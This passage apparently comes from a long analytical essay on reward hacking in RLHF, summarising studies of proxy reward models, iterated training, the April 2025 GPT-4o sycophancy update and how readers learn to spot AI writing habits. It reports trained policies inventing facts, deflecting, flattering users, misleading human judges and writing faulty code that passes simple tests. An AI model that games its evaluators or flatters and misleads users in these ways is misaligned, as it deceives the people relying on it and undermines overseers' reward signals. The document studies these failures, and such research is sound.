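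They then asked each policy 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Unbacked share of gain | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
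| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy scored confidently invented answers about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation above honest admissions of uncertainty, and the policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. The policies trained against it learned to deflect, usually by explaining how the user could look up the answer, and one of them hardly answered anything.

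The starting models already invented details in most cases, so training against the Qwen proxy mainly removed the exceptions. Training against the Llama proxy caused a much larger change that was harder to foresee. On the Llama model's early answers, that proxy had also scored some inventions above honest uncertainty, by up to 0.56 standard deviations. The policy still moved to deflection, presumably because deflection scored even higher. A developer who checks only how a reward model scores the starting model's answers may therefore miss the tactic that training eventually produces.

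Sycophancy persisted but did not grow. Both proxies scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, although the gold reward scored the sycophantic answers 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Under the drift-penalty formula, an advantage of zero multiplies the odds of using a tactic by e⁰ = 1, which leaves them unchanged. Accordingly, the measured tendency to follow wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting value in every pairing, though one policy gave so few definite answers that its figure is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that favoured agreement, which fits what Shapira and colleagues found on the questions where agreement scored higher.

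Headings, lists and other formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unbacked gain when a Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4 percent under the Llama proxy. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in successive versions of three larger public models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common at the stage that trains on preferences, and stayed level at the next stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

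These results don't measure how much a tactic loses power as it becomes common, because the gold reward models are also fixed evaluators and would score the thousandth bulleted list as highly as the first. If users tire of such answers, the true unbacked share is higher than 41 to 66 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tried audits, in which the gold score replaces the proxy score for some answers and the policy receives a penalty for reward that the gold score doesn't support. They varied how often they checked while keeping the expected penalty constant. With no audits, judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66.6 percent of the time. Checking 2 percent of answers with a heavy penalty raised this to only 67.2 percent, while checking 20 percent with a light penalty raised it to 71.4 percent. Frequent checks discourage answers that the proxy overrates. But the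 penalty for each answer didn't depend on how many others resembled it, so audits wouldn't discourage a tactic that is harmless in a single answer but tiresome when repeated across many.

### From fooled reward models to fooled people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that tactics that raise a reward model's score can also work on people. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer more often afterwards, by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The trained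 models had become better at making up evidence and at writing faulty code that passed simple tests.

Later work has weakened this result as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story experiments. They found that the training program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer, and that the reward model saw no story at all. The policy could seldom learn to be right, so it could improve only by sounding right. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent in the one setting they reran, and they found no sign of the policy exploiting the reward model.

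Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, so the original finding that people were fooled still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The dispute is about how often normal training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their rerun suggests that this incentive matters much less when the policy can earn its reward by being correct. This is consistent with Wang's results, in which proxies that could not check facts received invented or evasive answers.

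*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After training on feedback, a model received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80 percent of its answers. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Raters who might tire

The reward model freezes raters' judgments at the time of collection, so any impatience they would later feel with an overused tactic doesn't affect the policy's reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, in which the answers that train the reward model come from the starting model, before reinforcement learning has changed its habits. Suppose that 100 raters make 10,000 comparisons and that the starting model opens 1 percent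 of its answers with praise. About 200 of the 20,000 answers contain praise, or two for each rater, which is too few to make anyone impatient. By the time the policy opens 99 percent of its answers with praise, the raters have stopped making comparisons.

Raters do bring outside experience to the job. A rater who is already tired of flattering chatbots may mark praise down from the first comparison, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Its resistance to flattery then stays fixed for as long as developers use it, even if the public becomes less tolerant in the meantime. It does little to help if some raters tire of flattery halfway through the job, because the reward model learns from all the judgments together, with no record of how many compliments a rater had already seen. It ends up averaging the judgments of tired raters with those of raters who were still fresh.

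Developers have other reasons to want newer judgments. Lambert lists the need to collect preferences on the current model's own outputs as one of the two main challenges of preference data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes *offline* training, which uses only preferences that developers collected beforehand, from *online* training, which can collect more during training. Online collection at least lets raters see a tactic as often as the policy currently uses it.

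Even then, a rater who compares two answers to one request can express annoyance at praise only if one of them lacks it. As Shapira and colleagues point out for agreement, only such mixed pairs can change how answers that show a behaviour are rewarded relative to answers that don't. If the policy opens 99 percent of its answers with praise, about 2 percent of pairs will be mixed. In almost all the others, both answers will open with praise, so even a rater who is sick of compliments will have to choose one that has them.

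## What changes when evaluators are updated during training

Developers can collect fresh judgments through *iterated training*, which repeats the whole process in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes two answers to each of a set of requests, and judges say which they prefer. Developers then train a new reward model on those choices and train the policy against it. In the next round, judges compare the new policy's answers, so they see whatever it has learned to do.

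When a tactic loses power because it has become common, that loss can affect this training loop only through the judges' choices between responses. The loss changes the reward once developers have trained the next reward model, and it changes the policy's behaviour only after another round of training. In the first round, the policy learns to overuse a tactic before anyone has judged it at its new prevalence. If developers release that policy, the public will encounter the overused tactic before training can correct it.

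The correction may also overshoot. Suppose raters tire of the invented tactic exactly as the public does, but recover between rounds. In each round, developers restart from a model that uses the tactic in 1 percent of messages and apply the light drift penalty of 0.05. The table shows how often the resulting policy uses the tactic.

| Round | Reward model trained on the latest judgments | Reward model trained on all judgments so far |
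|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 40% |

When the policy is trained on only the latest judgments, it swings between heavy use of the tactic and almost none. Raters who see the tactic very often mark it down so heavily that the next policy drops it, and raters who then hardly see it score it as highly as before. Giving every round of judgments equal weight reduces the swings, and use of the tactic settles at about 40 percent.

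### Four rounds with an unchanging judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers by picking the better answer. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 70 or 160 million parameters, on those choices and then optimised the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

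The experiment tested for *overoptimisation*, in which the small reward model's score keeps rising while the judge's score stalls or falls. Overoptimisation was severe after one round, and the judge's average score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point. The gap between the two scores narrowed with each further round, but the gains diminished after the third and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Even where the average scores were close, the distributions of scores moved apart again when the policy drifted far.

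Pooling the preferences from every round worked better than using only the latest round's or sampling from each. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and in one setup of this kind the judge's average score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

The judge never changed, so retraining could only correct the small reward models' errors in predicting its judgments, including errors on kinds of answers that the first policy rarely wrote. The experiment is therefore good evidence that iteration can remove exploits the judge would have rejected from the start. It doesn't test whether iteration removes tactics that work on judges at first but lose their effect with repeated exposure.

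The advice to pool judgments may not apply when the judges change. Suppose the public's trust in the invented tactic never recovers, and raters score it at 0.6 in the first round and zero in every later one. The pooled average would be 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.15, so the tactic would keep some advantage over honesty until the fourth round. A reward model trained only on the latest judgments would stop favoring it in the second. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a compromise that gives older preferences less weight. In a simulation in which preferences shifted over 100 time steps, this did better than a standard method that treats all preferences alike. But the experimenters imposed that shift, whereas raters' weariness of a tactic would depend on the policy's earlier behavior.

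Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated training is a form of performative prediction. They add that their loop may not converge, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy a lot. The invented tactic's swings between 99 and 0.06 percent are an extreme case.

### Four conditions for a prevalence loss

For a prevalence loss to restrain a policy during training, four things have to be true:

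1. *Exposure*: evaluators meet the tactic as often as the public will.
2. *Learning*: they respond to it less as a result.
3. *Transmission*: their changed judgment reaches the reward.
4. *Foresight*: training looks far enough ahead to count the later loss.

Preference data that developers collect only once fail on exposure, since the raters finish before the policy has changed its habits.

Evaluators may not learn to resist a tactic, either. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift constantly with experience, but they may drift towards a tactic as well as away from it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who come to like what they are shown. Users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the picks become training data for the next model, and the users' tastes move a little towards whatever that model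 produces. If models are trained only on these picks, any kind of output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over, which is positive frequency dependence.

Wei and colleagues tried this with an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes. The share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users started out preferring cats, cats took over. When real photographs made up 90 percent of the training data, all ten kinds of picture stayed about equally common. But users' tastes moved only 1 percent of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so repeated selection for their original taste probably caused most of the increase in the pictures they preferred. The simulation also assumes that users come to like what they see more often, whereas real users might like one tactic more and another less as both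 became common.

### Raters who come and go

Collecting ratings repeatedly during training improves exposure, because raters judge what the policy writes now, but they may still see much less of it than the public does. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers and then leaves. A user who reads ten answers a day will have seen the same 200 answers' worth after 20 days, and will go on to see thousands. If new raters arrive for each round, no rater ever gets past that 20-day level of exposure. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a model's predictions come true in the sample it learns from while the wider population moves the other way. This would happen if raters grew used to a style while the public grew sick of it.

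When both answers come from the same policy, as they did for Wolf and colleagues, few pairs differ in an overused habit such as opening with praise, so raters also have few chances to show through their choices that they are tired of it. If one answer came from the starting model instead, which uses praise 1 percent of the time, the share of pairs that differ would rise from 2 to 98 percent. Raters could also report repetition directly.

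*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's developers regularly asked raters whether an answer was "templated", meaning that it repeated a pattern found across many answers or conversations. The developers also tracked particular habits, including "OMG", which appeared in about 4 percent of responses, and filtered repetitive phrases out of the training data. Filtering and related measures cut such phrases by 60 percent in live use.

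Emojis were harder to control, and their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 increased *engagement depth*, a measure of how much active users interacted with the characters, by 18.2 percent, but version 12 reduced it by 2.9 percent. Users may have tired of the emojis, but Nie and colleagues mainly blame overoptimisation. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. Both explanations could be true, and the data don't distinguish between them.

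Whatever the cause, the staff responded to the emojis and the drop in engagement by changing the rating guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15. Emoji use fell, but the share of answers containing emojis was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. A developer who watches for repetition can therefore partly make up for rotating raters' lack of memory, but only for habits that somebody has thought to count.

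Apart from such adjustments, Nie and colleagues kept the guidelines the same so that judgments from different months would agree. This makes the judgments easier to pool, but it could also hide a change in raters' taste if they apply the written rules even when an answer irritates them.

The reward models still lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted which answers to recorded conversations raters would prefer 72.5 percent of the time in September's batch, but only 56 to 58 percent in three later batches. For conversations that raters held themselves, its accuracy dropped from 61 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Changes in the policy's behavior, the conversations or the raters could each have contributed. *EvoRS* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may not be able to tell a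 policy's answers apart after the policy changes.

### Users' live reactions

Live users see a chatbot's tactics as often as it actually uses them, and can grow tired of the tactics. Their reactions come closest to meeting the conditions of exposure and learning, but transmission to the model depends on how developers use those reactions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million past conversations with the Meta AI chatbot to predict which answers users would give a heart. They then gave this prediction different weights in training and tested each resulting policy on at least a million user requests. A low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a higher one raised it by 28 percent.

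The policy also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often leave one as they end a chat. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with the light weight and 2.8 percent with the heavier one, and the policy sometimes said it when the user didn't want to leave. Even if each extra goodbye had still been twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total by only about 2 percent, so most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone. The overall figure doesn't show whether goodbyes became less likely to get a heart as they became more common.

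Even if they did fall, the reward would not have changed during that training run, because the reward model was fixed. It had been trained on live data, but that data recorded reactions to an older policy that seldom said goodbye. Developers would have to retrain it on the new reactions before the policy's habit of saying goodbye could lower its reward.

Predicting long-term effects is a greater difficulty. A heart rewards the message it is attached to, so if cheerful goodbyes make users slightly less likely to return next month, no single goodbye is penalized. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but they also found that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual answers. Nie and colleagues selected training examples partly by whether the user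 replied within ten minutes, and they tested new versions for seven days. A style that people like for only a week can pass a trial that short. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o after releasing it.

A faster route is to let each user correct the model directly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a record of each user's preferences and revises it when they change. Someone who is tired of compliments could say so once and stop receiving them, without anyone having to train a new reward model. This would help only users who notice the tactic and object to it.

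### Counting the later loss

Even with perfect raters, a training loop can fail to account for how its updates change later scores. In the invented example, training on pooled judgments settled at a prevalence of 40 percent because each round treated the latest scores as fixed. Under the same drift penalty, a sole sender that accounted for the tactic losing power as it spread would stop at about 23 percent. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same shortfall in earlier methods for policies that change their own environment. Those methods treat the environment as fixed within each round, so they reach a stable policy instead of the best one.

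Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what standard iterated training leaves out. A policy's answers become data for the next reward model, so each answer affects future scores as well as earning one now. A policy that took this into account would maximise

current score + the answer's expected effect on future scores

while standard methods maximise only the current score. The policy can then exploit an error in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce the error. Their smaller experiments suggest that this is particularly likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

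In a simplified version of Gauthier and colleagues' correction, the extra term is −(r − U)·g, where r is the answer's score, U is its true value, and g measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own score. An overrated answer therefore loses reward before the next reward model corrects its score. Since developers don't know U, Gauthier and colleagues also devised an estimate based on how the score changed between the last two reward models. If an answer's score has just fallen, the estimate lowers its reward further.

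Both versions were tested on a policy with 1 billion parameters, with a frozen model supplying the preferences. Another model compared each version's answers to 817 questions with those of a policy trained in the standard way. The version that could consult the source of the preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The version that relied on the estimate won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, a small but statistically significant advantage.

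This helps predict how the reward model will change but not how people will, because U stays the same however often a tactic appears. The estimate might still help with raters who tire of a tactic, since it would exaggerate the first drop in the tactic's score and so make the correction happen sooner. Nobody has tested it on such raters.

A policy with foresight about people might also change its audience instead of holding back, as Krueger and colleagues found in their simulated news service. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines policies that can change what people want and finds that existing training methods may reward questionable influence. It compares eight definitions of what such a policy should aim for, and each one either can fail to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

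### Evaluators that learn alongside the policy

An evaluator that learns during training can react much sooner than a panel of raters. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony, the policy repeated a few simple chords. They then added a *discriminator*, a second model that learns to distinguish the policy's chords from those in real music, and rewarded the policy for chords that the discriminator classified as real. Once the policy relied on the same few chords, the discriminator could recognise them and the reward fell. In simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians, the resulting policy played more varied chords and adapted faster.

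The added reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the music is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect discriminator judges messages only by whether they contain a given tactic. If q is the tactic's share of the human examples and x its share of the policy's messages, the reward for using it is

ln(1 + q/x)

When q is 1 percent, this reward is 0.69 if the policy also uses the tactic 1 percent of the time, and 0.01 if the policy uses it 99 percent of the time. The reward falls as the tactic becomes more common, unlike a fixed evaluator's score. Adding it to the invented tactic's scores of 0.6 and 0.15 would make the tactic and honesty equally rewarding when about 3.4 percent of messages used the tactic.

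That is far below the 37.5 percent that would suit a sole sender, because the discriminator penalizes whatever is rare in the human examples, including habits that people would welcome. If the examples were full of flattery, it would not penalize the policy for flattering just as much. Frequent updates can also make training unstable, because the reward keeps changing, so Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator only when the policy had recently been fooling it well enough.

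Most other evaluators that learn from an opponent get better at penalising wrong or exploitative answers, but the penalty doesn't depend on how common such answers are. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) had one model search for weaknesses in a frozen reward model while an auditor learned to detect the resulting exploits. When they trained the final policy, the auditor reduced the reward for suspicious answers. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the opponent inserts errors into sound reasoning, and the reward model learns to find them. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against reward models hardened by adversarial training drifted less, and an AI judge preferred their answers.

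Another approach updates the *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) proposes revising it continually as the policy improves, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric's author to restore distinctions that the current criteria no longer make. If every answer opened with praise, a criterion that rewarded praise would no longer separate good answers from bad, and a useful revision would replace it. That would remove the reward for praise, but nothing would push its use back down unless a new criterion penalised it. The judge that applies the rubric in the second paper is also frozen, so it wouldn't become less receptive to praise on its own.

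When an evaluator is updated during training, the policy can disguise a tactic instead of giving it up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and evaluator may settle into a new and better hidden form of exploitation. A disguise that gets past an evaluator trained on thousands of earlier attempts may also be unfamiliar to people. If so, the public would encounter the tactic while it was still rare and most effective.

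## What users learned to recognize after AI models were released

A tactic that gets past the evaluators in training soon becomes common after release. Fraud scripts spread gradually, as one fraudster copies another. If a script started with one recipient and the number doubled every month, it would take about 29 months to reach 500 million people, giving early victims more than two years to warn the rest. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could change the model behind it in two days.

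Such a jump helps a tactic at first because nobody has been warned about it. But it also makes the tactic wear out sooner, because millions of people meet the same habit in the same week and can easily compare experiences. Someone who receives an extravagant compliment in private may believe it, but will find it harder to believe after seeing a hundred strangers post the same one.

### How alike the models are

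If each company's models had different habits, each habit would reach only that company's users. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a good deal of overlap between models. They gave 25 language models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

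Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the overlap. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains, but Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett did, and they found that models' answers to creativity tasks were more alike than people's, according to *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026).

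A tactic is a particular device, so how often it recurs matters more than how similar whole answers are on average. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river, though the rest included dozens of rarer comparisons. But comparing time to a river isn't an attempt to persuade anyone, and neither team counted flattery or other persuasive devices across companies.

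Models from different companies also differ in some of their writing habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by many models and asked which company's model had written each. It was right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Users who switch companies may therefore stop seeing some habits but still see others.

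### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

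The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked ratings and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

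In its earlier account, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Of the four conditions for a prevalence loss to restrain training, the main one missing here was foresight.

The published facts fit the explanation that flattery pleased a few testers and then lost its power once everybody was getting it, but they fit other explanations too. Complaints don't show how the average user felt. If one user in 500 had complained, OpenAI would have heard from a million people even if most users were still satisfied. Some behaviour was also objectionable from the start, since a model that urges someone to act on impulse does as much harm the first time as the fiftieth. And the update lasted only a few days, so heavy users had time to tire of it, but many people could have had only a few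 conversations.

A less obvious weakness of the A/B test is that nearly everyone still has the old model during such a test. Users who get the new model see its answers as often as they would after release, but few people are posting examples of the flattery or joking about it, so these users may never learn that the model praises everybody. Comparing how ratings changed as users had more conversations, both during the test and after release, could separate the effect of repeated exposure from the effect of the flattery becoming common, but OpenAI's two accounts don't include those figures.

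Other users wanted GPT-4o's manner back. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, and reported that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. The version these people missed was not the April update, and they might not have welcomed flattery that extreme, but they had apparently enjoyed a warm and agreeable manner through months of use. Users who found it irritating had probably moved to other models, which would leave mainly the people on whom it still worked, like the gamblers who never tire of Doctorow's slot machines.

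Experiments help explain why user ratings reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,604 people who considered personal conflicts with AI's help. Sycophantic answers made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated these answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. As in the experiments with the flattering department store, the encounters were brief, so the results don't show whether people would still prefer such answers after a month.

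### Who can recognise AI writing

Researchers have measured whether people recognise AI writing better than they have measured whether people tire of flattery. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read articles in batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half under the same headlines. On the first batch, four people who rarely or never used such models for writing identified 57 percent of the AI articles, but they also labelled 52 percent of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used the models for writing identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4 percent of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

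The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reader's verdict of "AI" indicates that an article came from AI. It is about 1.1 for inexperienced readers and about 23 for experienced ones. If one article in ten came from AI, an article that an inexperienced reader called AI would have an 11 percent chance of being so, barely more than an article picked at random. With an experienced reader, the chance would be about 72 percent.

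The experienced readers received no training or feedback from the researchers, so they must have already had the skill. Frequent chatbot use is good practice for recognizing AI text because users know that the chatbot wrote every answer. Someone who meets AI text only in other people's articles and emails may see just as much of it and learn very little, because nobody tells them which texts came from a machine.

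The near-perfect score overstates what a typical frequent user could do. After one reader did exceptionally well, the researchers recruited four others with similar backgrounds. They paid all five to examine each article and explain their verdict, so these readers took much more care than most people do with an email. Individual readers also made mistakes that don't show up in the result of the vote. One, who relied heavily on vocabulary, mistook 30 percent of the human articles for AI writing when the AI articles in the batch came from Claude, a model this reader had never used. Another caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17 percent when OpenAI's newer o1-pro wrote them, and none once the researchers told o1-pro to disguise its style.

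Less experienced readers do poorly at recognizing AI writing in most studies. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reported that 1,054 people could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. But about 98 percent of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very few human ones. The paper also reports only 2,318 judgments, which is inconsistent with 1,054 people each judging at least five texts, a total of more than 5,000. Other sources support the general finding. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), by the independent researcher Victor Dibia, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time. The Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports a similar failure with fiction.

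None of these studies tested frequent users on text from the models of late 2026. Such text still contains signs of its origin that other models can detect. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Many of the texts came from older models, but accuracy was nearly as high on stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended. People may not notice the same signs, and a model that recognises AI writing will not necessarily rate it lower.

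The signs people rely on may also be the first to disappear. Russell's experienced readers mentioned particular words most often, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and then formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. *StoryScope* (2026), an analysis of 61,608 stories, found more lasting differences in how the stories were built. AI stories had more explicit themes and neater chains of cause and effect, and they followed chronological order more closely. A writer can remove a suspicious word in seconds, but would have to rewrite much of the story to change its structure.

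Readers' preferences can change when the surface signs of AI writing disappear. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), both expert and ordinary readers preferred AI prose to that of trained human writers after the models were trained further on high-quality books. The experts' preferences shifted more, possibly because they had been judging by the clichés and ornate language that the extra training removed. If so, they had learned to resist those habits but not AI prose in general.

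### The rise and fall of "delve"

The word "delve" shows how quickly a sign of AI writing can lose its usefulness once people know about it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words that ChatGPT overused became much more common after its release. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified such words as signs of AI writing, and their use began to fall almost at once, while the use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

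Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using AI but removed the words that would give them away. The main rival explanation is that these words became less common because OpenAI changed its models, releasing GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that. Both causes could have contributed to the later decline, and Bekkerman, Li and colleagues mention both in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). They found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025 in the full text of 2.5 million papers.

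Most of ChatGPT's favourite words did not follow that path. Bekkerman and colleagues identified 796 words that surged after 2022 and only 71 that rose and then dropped. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts that used particular words in the journals of MDPI, a large scientific publisher:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
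|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

"Delve" became notorious although only about three in a thousand of these abstracts used it at its peak. "Enhance" was about 30 times as common in the same year and attracted much less notice. Readers seem to recognize a word as a sign of AI writing if people rarely used it before, even if it is still rare. People had always written "enhance", so a reader who sees it learns little about who wrote the sentence. "Underscore" doesn't fit this explanation, because it was at least as rare as "pivotal" before ChatGPT and its use was still growing in 2025. Researchers had publicly named "underscores" as a sign of AI writing by the middle of 2024, so publicity alone doesn't make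 writers stop using a word either.

The counts also measure how often authors used a word, whereas a prevalence loss concerns how well it worked. None of these studies tested whether readers thought less of an abstract that contained "delve". Authors may have dropped it because they feared embarrassment, even if few readers would have minded. The counts do show that the senders adapted quickly and with little effort. Geng and Trotta found that telling a model to avoid four notorious words made them less common in its revisions, though it didn't eliminate them. Newer models overuse different words. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's models and GPT-5 often put "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and that both words became unusually common in real titles from 2025.

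Readers who have learned to distrust "delve" may be watching for a habit of older models, and they may also distrust honest writers who happen to like the word. Desai and colleagues report that in May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but that the author was later cleared.

### Whether recognition makes AI less persuasive

People might still find an argument convincing even if they knew AI had written it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, later published in PNAS Nexus. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others nothing. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage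 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

Labels can still make people trust the sender less. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who admitted to using AI were trusted less. This is compatible with the results of Gallegos and colleagues, because someone can think less of an author for using AI and still accept the argument. The labels in that experiment also named only an author, not a tactic such as leaving out the best counterargument. People might resist a trick pointed out to them even if the word "AI" has no effect.

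Complaints about AI writing can remain rare in book reviews even when some readers recognize it. Dibia analysed 863 reviews of Amazon bestsellers that gave three stars or fewer, and found that 4.4 percent suggested AI had written the book. Half of one book's critical reviews did so, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars out of 5. Dibia collected the reviews over about a week in early 2026, which is too short a period to tell whether readers are becoming less tolerant.

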